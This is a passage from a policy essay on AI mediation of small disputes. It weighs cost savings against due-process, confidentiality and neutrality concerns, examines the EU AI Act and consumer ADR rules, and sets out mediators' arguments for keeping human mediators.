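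Her organisation also wants people to stay in charge, which limits the savings. The American Arbitration Association's *Highlights and Insights From the Justice Gap for SMEs Webinar* concludes that AI tools "must support justice, not automate it", with humans central to oversight and decisions. If a person has to review each settlement for half an hour, each additional dispute costs half an hour of that person's pay plus the $1. That may still be a very good bargain, but the cost isn't near zero.

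### The same arithmetic for the party that sues

Lower costs help anyone considering a claim, including companies that sue poor people. Debt buyers, for example, buy unpaid debts from lenders and try to collect them. Suppose a debt buyer wins 90% of its cases, because most defendants never respond, and collects on half of its judgments. Suing over a $400 debt then brings in an average of 0.9 × 0.5 × $400 = $180, which is not enough if each case costs $200 but is if each costs $50. That drop in cost lowers the smallest debt worth suing over from $444 to $111.

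A debt buyer with 10,000 similar claims can rely on its average result, whereas the tenant gets either $600 or nothing and may reasonably refuse the gamble. The company can also reuse its forms, data and software for every case. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (2025) reports that ten plaintiffs filed 80% of Connecticut's debt cases in 2024. It also cites a suggestion from the National Center for State Courts that AI has already contributed to a rise in filings.

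Access to lawyers is just as uneven. In Utah's debt and eviction cases in 2019, fewer than 4% of defendants had a lawyer, against more than 88% of plaintiffs. In Oregon's contract cases, under 1% of defendants and 99.9% of plaintiffs had one, according to the Debt Collection Lab. The gap was smaller in Utah's small claims courts, where 2.8% of debtors and 4.6% of creditors had lawyers, according to KSL's *New report shows big disparities in Utah courts*. But companies brought almost 85% of those claims, and an employee who files them every week needs a lawyer less than someone who has never been sued before.

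Defendants have an arithmetic of their own. In many American states they must file a formal written answer, sometimes for a fee of hundreds of dollars, as The Journalist's Resource explains. Utah's fee rules added a penalty. KSL reported that a creditor's lawyer could ask for US$350 if the debtor ignored the case and US$750 if the debtor answered. On a typical claim of US$1,200, ignoring the case therefore cost US$1,550, while answering and losing cost US$1,950. Answering was worthwhile only if

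chance of winning × US$1,950 > US$400 + cost of answering

If answering the letter had no other costs, a debtor needed a better than 20% chance of winning outright to make it worthwhile. Losing US$200 in wages raised that to 31%. Someone who owed the money had almost no chance of winning outright, so ignoring the letter could be the sensible choice. A free website removes the cost of answering but leaves the US$400 penalty in place.

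Mediation can help debtors more than a cheaper way to answer a lawsuit would, because they don't have to win to benefit. If creditors collect half of their judgments in full and nothing on the rest, a judgment for US$1,550 is worth an average of US$775 to them. A plan under which the debtor pays US$900 is then better for both sides, provided the debtor can keep up the payments. Creditors also collect part of some judgments, so the real room for a deal is smaller. Still, they have a financial reason to use a mediation service that produces payment plans debtors can afford.

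### Compared with what

Susskind told the committee that online systems should be compared with "what we actually have today", a system too expensive, slow and confusing for many people with good claims. Critics often compare them with a careful judge or a skilled mediator instead. The Law Gazette reported that in his 2019 book *Online Courts and the Future of Justice* he called his opponents "romantic transcendentalists rather than pragmatic comparativists". Orna Rabinovich-Einy, an Israeli law professor who studies online courts, similarly warns in The Algemeiner's *75% of Lawsuits Will be Handled Online Within a Decade* against romanticising human processes that produce unexplained rulings and unjust compromises.

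Rabinovich-Einy and Ethan Katsh, who set up eBay's first mediation pilot, also argue in *Digital Justice* (Katsh and Rabinovich-Einy, 2017) that new technology is increasing the number of disputes. They point out that people who are overcharged, find a mistake in their credit report or are harassed in an online game rarely go to court. Most live with the problem or pretend it doesn't matter. The two therefore want the means of resolving disputes to be as available as the means of causing them. They observe that no small claims court in the world handles as many cases as eBay.

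Claimants with small sums at stake often get no help today, and people sued over a debt often have a default judgment entered against them, which is how 71% of debt cases in Utah's district courts ended in 2019. An interviewee in GBH's *Consumer debt collection cases spike 60% in two years in Mass. courts* (2026) said that when defendants don't appear, decision-makers mostly rubber-stamp what the creditor asks for. Massachusetts then adds interest at 12% a year, or US$144 in the first year on a judgment of US$1,200. An AI mediator could be a large improvement even if it only got the two sides to discuss the amount.

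The comparison supports adding AI mediation where people now get no help, but not taking human mediators away from people who have them. A government that introduced AI mediators while closing legal aid offices would be creating the lack of help that the comparison takes as its starting point. The White House's proposal to end federal legal aid grants makes this a practical worry. Susskind replies that more legal aid money would often pay for an inefficient system, which is a fair criticism but doesn't help a tenant whose legal aid office has closed.

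Some help is also worse than none. An AI mediator might persuade the tenant to accept $50 and sign away the rest of the claim. A tenant who would otherwise have given up gains $50, but one who would have spent $50 pursuing a claim worth $360 loses $260. Whether a settlement helps depends on what the person would otherwise have done, and the mediator usually lacks that information. Agreements can also harm defendants. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) describes a widower struggling with medical bills who unwittingly agreed to give a hospital US$23,000 from the eventual sale of his house.

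### Hours, language and fear of court

Online services have attractions besides price. Courts mostly open during working hours, and more than 80% of Americans in a 2017 survey wanted more online access to them. Susskind argued that people with a disability or long-term illness could find an online process more convenient and "less traumatic" than going to a courthouse.

Delay matters most in family disputes. Jim Williams, a retired judge of the Supreme Court of Nova Scotia, argues in *Online Dispute Resolution, AI, and Access to Family Law Justice* that months of waiting let conflicts deepen and harm children, and that rural families have the fewest services. He sees the most promise in AI that moves parents away from fixed positions by suggesting several possible arrangements to both of them. He also says parents should get legal advice before any agreement becomes final, which is a sensible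 precaution but brings back an expense that many of these families could not afford.

Language models can translate and explain legal terms in plain words. E-Tafakna, a Tunisian service, already offers contracts and explanations in several languages. But according to the American Arbitration Association's account of a webinar held by the Hague Institute for the Innovation of Law, speakers warned that AI may work badly where nobody has digitised the legal materials or where legal terms vary widely. These places often have few lawyers, so the people who most need translation may get the least reliable version.

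A private exchange of messages also spares people a public hearing. That helps someone who is ashamed of a debt or frightened of a former partner, but it also helps a landlord who keeps every tenant's deposit and doesn't want the tenants to find out about each other.

### Tools for people without lawyers

In August 2025 the American Arbitration Association and Suffolk University in Boston opened a clinic where law students help design an online service for uncontested and lightly contested divorces. The plan included guided interviews, court forms and AI-powered guidance. Suffolk University's *Suffolk Law Names Former Chief Justice of Family Court* (2025) announced the clinic's director, John Casey, who used to run the Massachusetts family courts.

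The students first watched how people without lawyers managed. In Suffolk University's *Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly Reports on Clinic Innovations* (2026), Casey said some litigants came back to court two or three times because they could not complete the paperwork. The court rejected one filing over two unticked boxes. Correcting it took moments, but the parties had to travel and miss work again.

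The students then filled in the divorce forms themselves as invented characters. They misreported weekly income, left out assets and misunderstood clauses on whether the couple's agreement becomes part of the court's judgment or survives as a separate contract. The American Arbitration Association's *From Observation to Innovation* describes the resulting design, in which each question asks for a single fact and users can request clearer wording or open an explanation of a legal term. The students also wanted the software to pause before major commitments, ask screening questions suited to people who have suffered trauma, and offer a live person to anyone who feels overwhelmed.

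The team is building this on Civily, a platform from the Australian company Portable. The project was still in development in July 2026, so nobody yet knows whether it reduces rejected filings. It supports a modest version of the access argument, because its users need help with a procedure written for lawyers, and good forms may give them most of that help. The project offers little evidence about AI mediators, since couples who have already agreed don't need one. An older Australian service, Amica, goes further into negotiation over property and parenting, and according to Williams it has reportedly served thousands of separating couples since 2018.

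Two American projects use AI in debt cases. The American Arbitration Association's *Reimagining Fairness* describes a Lancaster County programme that steers consumer debt cases away from court, using AI for intake, eligibility checks, scheduling and drafting orders while staff make the decisions. The Los Angeles Superior Court is working with Stanford University on AI that helps staff check the documents behind debt claims. In preliminary evaluations, reviewers using it made 53% fewer errors and took 33% less time than reviewers without it. These checks protect defendants who never log in, which no AI mediator can do. But the reviews still take about two-thirds as long, so keeping a person involved limits the savings.

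### What the argument assumes

The best-supported premise is that there is large unmet need. The other premises concern what happens once a cheap service exists, and each can fail. People who are now shut out have to use the service, and so do respondents, since mediation needs both sides. The AI mediator has to help them reach settlements worth having. The weaker party must not give up more than they would have lost by doing nothing. And the cost has to fall for the whole service, including the staff who handle the hard cases, or people will wait for a case manager instead of a court.

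Supporters concede some of these uncertainties. The World Justice Project introduced its 2025 review of justice technology with a warning about significant risks. When MPs pressed Susskind about people who are not online, he accepted that "more thinking" was needed about which civil claims under £10,000 belonged online, according to Legal Futures' *Susskind clashes with MPs on digital exclusion*.

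## The due process objection and the safeguards offered in reply

Suppose a landlord claims $2,400 from a tenant who is two months behind on rent of $1,200 a month. The tenant has no lawyer. An AI mediator asks what she can afford and proposes $200 a month for a year, and she accepts with some relief. Her heating had not worked for four months. In many places the law reduces the rent for a home without heating, but nobody told her. If a tribunal would have cut her rent by 30% for those months, she agreed to pay $1,440 more than she owed.

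This invented case illustrates most of critics' due process concerns about automated mediation. A court should have given the tenant a hearing, a neutral decision-maker and a way to challenge the result, but the mediator gave her a payment plan. Part of the criticism would apply equally to a skilled human mediator, so it is an argument against mediation in general. Software adds a narrower set of problems, and in some respects it does better than a person.

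### Settlement without a public judgment

Owen Fiss, a Yale law professor, made the general argument in *Against Settlement* (1984). He attacked the American enthusiasm for alternative dispute resolution (ADR), which covers mediation, arbitration and other ways of ending disputes outside court. Fiss compared settlement to plea bargaining, in which an accused person pleads guilty in return for a lighter sentence. He argued that in both, people often consent under pressure, and courts clear their backlog without necessarily doing justice.

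Fiss thought supporters of settlement pictured two quarrelling neighbours of roughly equal means, when many lawsuits set a worker against a large corporation. The poorer side may lack the information to predict what a court would decide, may need the money immediately, or may be unable to pay for the case. The expense lowers the settlement even if nobody goes to court. If a claim is worth $1,000 at a hearing that would cost the claimant $300, the other side can offer $700, and the claimant gains nothing by refusing. Fiss accepted that rich defendants are sometimes just as anxious to settle, but doubted that this happened often.

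An AI mediator makes the talks cheap, but the claimant's alternative to a deal is still a hearing that costs $300. A tribunal that cut that cost to $50 would raise the lowest offer worth accepting to $950. On Fiss's reasoning, then, cheap adjudication helps the weaker party more than cheap mediation does, and a government with money for only one of them should probably start with the tribunal.

A judge can also reduce the imbalance by asking questions, calling witnesses and inviting outsiders to contribute. Fiss admitted that these measures make only a small difference, but none of them are available in settlement. A question about the condition of the flat could have been worth $1,440 to the tenant.

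His other main point is that the public loses something when parties settle. He sees judges as public officials whose job is to interpret the values in constitutions and statutes and bring reality into line with them. They have to wait for cases to reach them, so each settlement takes away an opportunity to do that job. Fiss wanted people to recognise that when parties settle, "society gets less than what appears", though he did not want to force anyone to litigate.

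All of this applies to human mediators too, but automation increases the number of cases settled. A platform might settle every dispute about broken heating in a city, so that no tribunal rules on how much rent tenants owe when the heating fails. Later tenants would have no ruling to cite when they bargain. The loss is greatest when one company treats thousands of people unlawfully in the same way and settles with each of them privately.

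Most small disputes, though, would not end in a reasoned judgment even without a settlement. Many debt cases end in a default judgment, which involves no interpretation of the law. Fiss drew his strongest examples from school desegregation, prisons and antitrust, which nobody proposes to hand to an AI mediator. *Three Things To Be Against* (2010), part of a debate on Fiss's article 25 years later, argues for more nuance on many of the issues he raised. It notes that devoted supporters of ADR hear "settlement" as "agreement" and find opposition to it baffling. A platform could partly answer the objection by publishing how often each large company appears in its disputes, what people complain about and how the cases end. That would reveal patterns that private settlements hide, though it would not create a precedent.

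### Consent without knowledge of rights

Mediation takes its authority from consent, and the tenant's consent was not fully informed. She understood the monthly payment and pressed the button, but she did not know she was giving up a defence. A human mediator could easily have left her in the same position. Facilitative mediators generally avoid giving legal advice, partly because explaining a defence to one side looks like taking that side.

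Software makes the mistake easier to miss. A human mediator who hears that the flat was freezing may suggest calling a tenants' advice line. A language model might do the same, but this depends on its instructions and on what the tenant types. A figure on a screen can also look like a calculation of what she owes, even though the $200 was based on her income and not on the law.

Software also identifies only the account that accepted the terms. Fiss worried about lawyers, union leaders and officials who settle on behalf of people who never agreed. The same can happen online when a tenant shares the lease with a flatmate, who may find out about the plan only after it starts.

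A program can show every tenant the same checked page about repairs before it mentions any money, at no extra cost per case. Human mediators vary much more in what they tell tenants. Whether tenants see this information therefore depends on the platform's design, and so on the designer's incentives. If landlords pay for the platform, they would probably prefer that it leave the page out.

She should also know that she is talking to software. Bergen and Kraus told their preparation system to disclose this only when asked. Someone who believes a person is listening may assume that person would speak up about a bad deal.

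Consent is weaker still when a party has to take part. Prince, in *AI and online mediation reshape civil justice*, notes that mediation in England no longer quite fits its traditional definition as voluntary, because courts may now order parties to try it. The usual defence is that a court can compel people to attend without compelling them to agree. This distinction is reasonable, since people who attend can still refuse every offer. But it protects them less if they don't know how strong their position is, and a tenant sent to mediation by a court may well mistake the mediator's proposal for the court's opinion.

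Automation makes compulsory mediation easier to justify in one way, since answering messages from home is a smaller burden than taking a day off work. But the court is then ordering people to give private information to a system they did not choose, often one run by a company. A court that requires AI mediation should therefore let people decline the software and go to a human mediator or straight to a decision, without penalty.

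### Neutrality that nobody can inspect

Human mediators have biases too, and they work in private. Prince accepts that human neutrality is never absolute, but says it rests on professional standards and ethical duties. An AI system's output depends on its data and design, and outsiders often cannot tell how the system reached a conclusion. She worries that people will rely on output they don't fully understand.

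People may also trust AI too readily. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy's *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution* reviews research on how people view AI in legal settings, where impartiality is among the reasons people give for preferring algorithms. A party who might watch a human mediator for bias may not think to do the same with a program.

A small bias in an AI mediator affects everyone who uses the program, not just the cases one human mediator would handle. If its proposals favoured landlords by $20 on average, no tenant could notice, but landlords would gain $2 million a year across 100,000 disputes.

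Detecting this takes a lot of data. Suppose settlements in similar disputes vary with a standard deviation of $300, and an auditor compares them with settlements from a mediator known to be even-handed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a $20 difference at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs this many settlements from each:

2 × 300² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 20² ≈ 3,500

If detecting a bias takes about 3,500 cases, a human mediator who handles 200 a year would need more than 17 years to produce enough, so the bias would probably go unnoticed. A platform that handles 100,000 cases a year would produce enough in under two weeks. An auditor can also give a program the same invented dispute a thousand times and change only which side is the company, which is impossible with a human mediator.

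Software is therefore easier to inspect than a human mediator, but only for someone with access to it. The tenant has no access, and the company has little reason to look for a bias that pleases its customers. An audit also goes out of date when the company changes the model. Rule, who has spent his career building ODR systems, warns in his slides that "it's easy to build an online kangaroo court". He lists perverse incentives and monitoring ongoing compliance among the ethical issues for platform designers.

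### Confidential statements on a company's computers

A mediator has to learn things that a party would not tell the other side. The tenant might admit that her sister could lend her $1,000, or that she plans to move out in the spring. Any mediator can reveal these confidences, but a human who hears them on the phone may keep only a few notes. An AI mediator needs the whole conversation in writing, and the platform may send it to a second company that runs the language model.

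Prince warns that AI systems may keep or reuse uploaded documents in ways that users cannot see. Sharing legally privileged material, such as a lawyer's advice, with a public AI tool may also waive the privilege. The parties can cause leaks themselves, since they can easily record an online session in secret and transcription tools may store everything automatically. Someone who pastes a settlement into a chatbot to have it explained may breach its confidentiality terms, and a tenant without a lawyer has good reason to want that explanation.

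An ordinary promise of confidentiality also doesn't cover what a large service can learn by combining many cases. A company that has mediated 50,000 rent disputes knows roughly how much tenants at each income level will accept. If it sold that knowledge to landlords, they could open every negotiation close to the tenant's limit, even though the company had disclosed nothing a particular tenant said. Hiding negotiation messages from the decision-maker, as the CRT does, would not prevent this.

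### No reasons, no findings, no appeal

A losing party can challenge a judgment by attacking its reasons, but any mediated settlement can stand without reasons because it rests on the parties' agreement. The law releases people from agreements made through fraud, threats or certain kinds of mistake, but a tenant who didn't know about a defence will rarely qualify.

Fiss described how, when one side later returns to court, the judge who has to enforce or change the deal never heard the evidence and has no findings to work from. Suppose the tenant makes four payments and misses the fifth, and the landlord sues on the plan. She has paid $800, and the judge sees only the missed payment and a signed plan under which she owes another $1,600. If a tribunal had considered the heating, her whole debt would have been $960, and she would have $160 left to pay.

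If a party asks an AI mediator why it proposed $200 a month, the language model will produce a fluent explanation, but it writes that explanation afterwards, and it may not reflect how the model arrived at the figure. A service could instead calculate its proposals with a published formula, as Smartsettle ONE does, so that anybody could check the calculation. That works for a payment schedule but is much harder for a suggestion about who should apologise.

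### The replies, tested on the tenant's plan

Supporters reply that mediation binds only those who agree, that the parties can still go to court, and that software keeps a log, unlike mediation in a private room. All three points are true, but some help the tenant much more than others.

The requirement that parties agree to a settlement protects her least, because she did agree. The right to refuse helps someone who can tell when a proposal is bad, and she had no way to tell. It does protect her from a mediator that tries to impose terms, so a faulty AI mediator is much less dangerous than a faulty AI judge.

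The open court would have helped her before she signed. Suppose her defence had a 60% chance of succeeding. Her expected debt at a hearing was then

0.6 × $960 + 0.4 × $2,400 = $1,536

which is $864 less than the plan. Even if the hearing had cost her $200 in lost wages and other expenses, she would have been $664 better off. Once she has signed, the court is mainly a place where the landlord can enforce the agreement.

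If she had ignored the claim, she would probably have faced a default judgment for $2,400 plus the landlord's fees, payable at once, and perhaps lost her home. The plan is clearly better than that, but she would have done better if the mediator had asked about repairs.

The log is the strongest of the replies, but it would help an auditor far more than the tenant. It might show that she mentioned the cold in her third message and that the mediator then asked about her payday. To use that evidence, she would need a reason to look for it, a right to see it and somebody willing to reopen the deal. An auditor could search 10,000 logs for tenants who mentioned disrepair and then agreed to pay in full. Human mediators don't usually record their sessions, so nobody can search them in this way.

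Keeping a log also conflicts with confidentiality, because the record an auditor needs to find a pattern of bad deals contains all the tenant's admissions. A service can reduce the conflict by binding auditors to secrecy, removing names and setting a date for deletion. Deleting everything immediately might protect privacy better, but it would also destroy any evidence that the service treated people badly.

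### Whether the EU AI Act covers an AI mediator

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. High-risk systems are legal but subject to heavy duties. According to Aceris Law's *Who Bears Responsibility for AI in Arbitration?* (2026), these include managing risks, governing data, documenting the system, keeping records and providing human oversight. These duties would answer much of the objection about neutrality.

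Point 8(a) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, and AI meant "to be used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". Recital 61, an explanatory passage, limits the second category to proceedings whose outcomes "produce legal effects for the parties".

A facilitative AI mediator almost certainly falls outside the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) set two conditions for a system used in alternative dispute resolution (ADR) to count as high-risk. The outcome must have legal effects for at least one party, and the system must be intended to help the ADR body interpret facts and law or apply the law to the facts. A mediator that asks about priorities and carries offers does neither of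 these legal tasks. The Commission adds that a procedure ending in a voluntary agreement or a non-binding recommendation does not meet the condition on legal effects, which also excludes most evaluative mediators.

| System | Assesses the law or facts? | Outcome has legal effects, in the Commission's sense? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI mediator that only helps the parties talk, ordinary settlement | No | No | No |
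| AI mediator that predicts what a tribunal would award, ordinary settlement | Yes | No | No |
| AI mediator that only helps the parties talk, settlement made enforceable by a court | No | Possibly | No |
| AI mediator that predicts what a tribunal would award, settlement made enforceable by a court | Yes | Possibly | Possibly |
| AI that drafts an arbitrator's binding award | Yes | Yes | Probably |

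The "possibly" entries arise because an EU directive on mediation lets parties ask a court or other authority to make their agreement enforceable, with the same effect as a judgment. The Commission leaves the question of legal effects to national law, case by case. This is awkward for developers, who must classify a system by its intended purpose before anyone uses it, while the parties decide about enforcement at the end of the mediation. A service that advertises a court order with every agreement would find it harder to argue that it falls outside the category.

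The American Arbitration Association offers an AI arbitrator that analyses the claims and drafts an award for a human arbitrator to review and issue. Aceris Law considers the system's classification unclear, although the Commission's draft treats AI that drafts court decisions as high-risk even if it does not make the decision itself.

The arbitration commentary *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (Wolters Kluwer, 2026) finds the line between arbitration and mediation sensible. An arbitrator's award binds even a losing party who rejects it, so the line makes sense for large commercial disputes between parties with lawyers. It suits the tenant less well. The Commission's draft states that a mediated agreement doesn't generally have binding legal force, but a signed settlement is ordinarily a contract, and a landlord can sue on it. The tenant's plan would be classed as having "no legal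 effects" even though it would have legal consequences for her.

Where courts routinely make settlements enforceable, the conditions also give developers who want to avoid the duties a reason to leave out the part that would help a tenant most. An AI mediator that explained the rules on broken heating and estimated the rent reduction would be applying the law to the facts and could be high-risk, while one that ignored the heating and proposed a payment schedule would not be. A general page about tenants' rights is also less likely to be classified as high-risk, since the Commission treats court chatbots that give information about procedures and remedies as outside the category.

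For courts that run their own AI mediators, the relevant part of point 8(a) is the one on judicial authorities. The Commission counts a body as a judicial authority only while it performs judicial functions, so a court's mediation service would probably fall outside point 8(a) too. It could be covered if the system also summarised the parties' main arguments for the judge who later decides the case.

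In July 2026, sixteen arbitral institutions, including the American Arbitration Association, objected to another part of the draft, in which the Commission lists arbitral institutions among the ADR bodies. They replied that they administer cases while the arbitrators decide them. That distinction is a good one for arbitration, but it would work badly for an AI mediator with no human in charge, because only the organisation that runs the service could be held responsible.

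None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended the Act. The duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to a summary of the rules on reporting serious incidents by Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. Article 50 of the Act also requires chatbots that deal directly with people to make clear that they are AI, whether or not they are high-risk. An AI mediator that disclosed this only when asked would probably break that rule.

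### Notice and human review in consumer disputes

The newer *Directive (EU) 2025/2647* (2025), which amends the EU's rules on ADR between consumers and businesses, is more relevant to ordinary small disputes. According to Portolano Cavallo's *ADR in the digital era*, a service that uses automated tools in decision-making must tell the parties before the procedure begins, and they can ask for a human review. The reviewer must be a competent person from the ADR organisation, according to Conventus Law. The safeguards also cover software that doesn't count as AI, so a service cannot avoid them by using simple rules instead of a language model.

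These safeguards fit automated decisions better than they fit mediation. The European Commission reads "decision-making" as covering actions that influence whether a body takes a dispute or how the dispute ends, but not purely administrative tasks. An AI mediator's proposal arguably influences how the dispute ends. But the reviewer examines the outcome, which in mediation is the party's own agreement. A reviewer who checked only whether the tenant had accepted the plan would approve it. To protect her, the reviewer would have to check whether she had known about her defence, and be able to cancel the plan if she hadn't. The directive covers consumer disputes, so her landlord would also have to count as a business, and she would have to ask for the review.

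### The professional standards and the 2026 guidance

Apart from European legislation, the main rules are voluntary. The National Center for Technology and Dispute Resolution (NCTDR) and the International Council for Online Dispute Resolution (ICODR) published joint ODR standards in May 2022. The standards require services to be accessible, accountable, competent, confidential, equal, fair and impartial, legal, secure and transparent.

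The standards require services to allow audits, show users the results, and have people oversee how an AI system reaches an outcome. Services must tell the parties who will see their data, what for, and whether and when it will be deleted. They must also disclose how far the technology restricts or generates the options on offer, and state in advance whether the result will be enforceable. A service that followed all this would have answered most of the objections about neutrality and confidentiality. It could still have offered the tenant the same plan, because the standards don't require a service to tell a party about a defence. The nearest provision asks a service to try to ensure that its technology gives no party an informational advantage, but her landlord's advantage came from knowing the law.

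Services certify themselves by declaring that they comply and promising to answer questions about how. NCTDR can then put them at the top of its list of providers, though it says this is not an endorsement. Self-certification lets careful services explain their practices but does little about careless ones.

In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted the standards in full as the principles of ISO 32122, a guide to offering ODR in e-commerce. NCTDR's *ISO publishes new standard on ODR* describes ISO as a developer of voluntary standards. Unless laws, contracts or large marketplaces require compliance, UMass Amherst overstated the guide's reach in expecting it to "govern billions of e-commerce disputes" a year. The guide could still have influence if courts or shopping platforms refuse to buy systems that don't comply. Because it is limited to e-commerce, it doesn't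 cover disputes about rent.

NCTDR and ICODR released further guidance on AI in 2026 for judges, lawyers, mediators and arbitrators. According to UMass Amherst (2026), it tells them to disclose when they use AI, understand the tools, protect sensitive information and maintain human oversight. These professionals remain responsible for decisions they make with AI's help. The guidance also includes a checklist of questions about access, fairness, legal compliance and data protection to ask before adopting a tool.

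Holding the practitioner responsible works well when a human mediator uses AI to summarise documents, because one identifiable person answers for the result. It works less well when an AI mediator deals with the parties alone, since no practitioner is present to take responsibility. The American Arbitration Association's *AAAI Standards for AI in ADR* partly address this problem by giving duties to the organisations that run services as well as to mediators and arbitrators. Under the standards, those organisations should design AI with human oversight and keep control over critical decisions. A tenant's surrender of a defence is arguably a critical decision, but a service that wants cheap settlements has a reason to define the term narrowly.

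### Compulsory mediation in England

England has settled the question of compulsion largely without addressing AI. In 2023 the Court of Appeal held in *Churchill v Merthyr Tydfil* that judges may pause a case or order the parties to try to settle it out of court. A 2004 case had led lawyers to think that courts lacked this power. Wang, in *Technical and Legal Solutions for Mandatory Mediation in the Global Digital Society*, explains that such an order must preserve the essence of the right to go to court and be a proportionate way to reach a fair, quick and affordable result. The power was added to the civil procedure rules in October 2024, and since May 2024 parties to small claims under £10,000 have had to take part in the courts' own mediation service.

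On consent, the parties must attend mediation but need not settle, and a judge decides the case if mediation fails. A party who refuses to attend without a valid reason can have to pay costs. On disclosure, the rules Wang describes cover attendance rather than technology, and Wang leaves safeguards for AI in mediation to further legislation. These rules therefore give a party who objects to an AI mediator no specific right to a human one, and the party would have to argue that the objection is a valid reason for refusing. This matters little while human mediators run the service but would become very important if software replaced them.

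The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) addresses access to court more directly. It says that providers of online ADR should make sure people know they never lose their right to go to court under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Telling people this is easy and useful, but a tenant who believes she owes the full $2,400 will still see no reason to go to court.

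### What the rules still leave to the service

The rules are strongest on disclosure. An EU resident who uses an AI mediator should learn that it is an AI, and a consumer should learn in advance about automated tools that influence the outcome. Data protection law and the ODR standards reasonably protect what a party tells the mediator, but they do less to stop a company from learning tenants' usual limits from thousands of cases. Every system described here preserves access to a court.

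Neutrality depends mostly on goodwill. The duties that would force a developer to test and document a system begin in December 2027 and probably won't cover most AI mediators, and the audits in the ODR standards are voluntary. None of these rules addresses Fiss's concern about public judgment, and perhaps mediation rules are the wrong place to address it. Lawmakers could instead require platforms to report repeated complaints about the same company to a regulator with the power to sue.

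The tenant's problem is the easiest to fix and the one the rules cover least. A service could ask both parties a short list of vetted questions about common defences before it suggests a figure, show them the same legal information, and give a party without a lawyer a week to withdraw after signing. In her case, one question would be about the heating. Landlords would lose some settlements, and a few tenants would use the week only to delay. But at a 60% chance of success, her defence had an expected value of $864, and asking the questions would cost the service almost nothing.

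## The objection that mediation needs a human mediator

A short list of vetted questions would probably have brought up the tenant's broken heating, but it would have been much less likely to reveal that she was frightened of her landlord. Many mediators think noticing such things is central to their work, so they object even to an AI mediator that knows the law, asks about every defence and treats both sides alike.

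The first argument for a human mediator is that people may not say what is really upsetting them. In *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professional mediators, with an average of 13.6 years' experience, about how they work. Caleb, who mediates in schools, gave the example of someone who demands a lower room temperature but is really upset about an uncle who died of pneumonia. An agreement about the thermostat would not address the grief. Caleb prefers to meet each party alone first to find out what is motivating them.

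People also judge a process by how it treats them, apart from what they get out of it. *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), by the social psychologists E. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, sets out evidence that people are more willing to accept a result that goes against them if they think the procedure was fair, and that having a chance to speak is a large part of what makes it seem fair. In a 1990 experiment by Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students received a target for a task. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only after it was final, and some not at all. Students who spoke after the target was final still thought the procedure fairer than those who never spoke. Lind and Tyler argue that a chance to speak matters because people take a respectful hearing from someone in authority as a sign that they count. If they are right,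 a hearing from a program may not have the same effect, however good its replies are.

Some mediators aim mainly to change how the parties relate to each other, rather than to reach a settlement. In *The Promise of Mediation*, Robert Bush and Joseph Folger call this transformative mediation. Its goals are empowerment, meaning that people regain a sense of control over their situation, and recognition, meaning that each can acknowledge the other's point of view. Mike, one of the interviewed mediators, described colleagues in a dispute who talk, agree to disagree and go back to work with nothing in writing. Measured by settlement rate, that mediation is a failure, while one in which two neighbours sign a deal and never speak again is a success.

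Finally, a human mediator can stop a session and has to answer for how it went. Stephen, another of the interviewed mediators, had a divorce case in which the husband wanted his wife out on the street. Stephen pressed the husband until the couple reached terms Stephen considered fair. Some of his colleagues would say he overstepped, but the couple knew he was responsible for that choice.

These arguments mix three claims that need different evidence. One working system is enough to disprove the claim that software cannot do parts of the job at all. To test the claim that software does the job worse, researchers have to compare it with trained mediators on the same disputes. To test the claim that a person matters even when the words are identical, they need an experiment that changes only who people think wrote the words.

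### Fear, coercion and the power to stop

An AI mediator that works by text can't hear a voice shake or see one party glance at the other before answering. This is a real limit, but for small disputes the realistic alternative is a human mediator on the phone, who can't see the parties either. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's case managers work by phone and email, and the failed mediation in the English counselling-fee case was a phone call.

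The limit matters most where there has been violence. Garcia Ayala and colleagues sketched an AI agent that would interview each party privately before a mediation, analyse what they say and how they say it, and tell the mediator to stop if the risk passed a threshold. They didn't build the agent, but used the sketch to work out how such a system would fail.

An AI mediator could miss most cases of violence between partners, since existing screening tools detect as few as 30% of them. It could also blame the wrong person, because a practised abuser may seem calm and reasonable while the victim stammers and contradicts herself.

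A mediation program that stopped whenever it detected violence could harm victims even when the detection was correct. Ana, a divorce mediator, sometimes takes cases with signs of violence if the victim has clearly decided to go ahead. These clients know they might get more in court, but they accept less to leave the marriage sooner. Ending the mediation would take away their quickest way out. Stopping a session is easy to automate, but deciding when to stop is harder because it depends on what the victim wants and whether she can safely say so.

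Human mediators miss things as well. Ivy ran a 30-minute session that seemed to go well, but the husband wrote to her afterwards to say that his wife was verbally abusive, which Ivy wouldn't otherwise have noticed. Garcia Ayala and colleagues think he told her because he trusted her, and doubt that people would trust an AI agent in the same way. They may be right, but the problem came out through a private written message, and software can offer that channel to everybody. Many family mediators have no substantive contact with the parties before the session, so private screening questions would be an improvement.

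Such a tool is best used to refer cases to a person, never to declare a case safe. Garcia Ayala and colleagues similarly suggest that a mediator could ask the software a narrow question, such as whether a session contains any evidence of coercion, and then make the judgement.

Nobody can hold a program accountable by striking it off a professional register. Its operator can still be liable, as Air Canada was when a tribunal treated its chatbot as part of its website. But without a human mediator, there is no individual who was there, knew what was happening and could have refused to continue.

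### How software compares with trained mediators

There is very little evidence on whether AI mediates worse than people do. McLaughlin's March 2026 review, *AI and Mediation*, found that no study had compared AI with a trained professional mediator on any task. The people it was compared with were always volunteers or law students, which makes AI look better than it should. Hale and Gratch's experiment has the same weakness. Their AI mediator lowered negative emotion, but their human mediators were crowdworkers.

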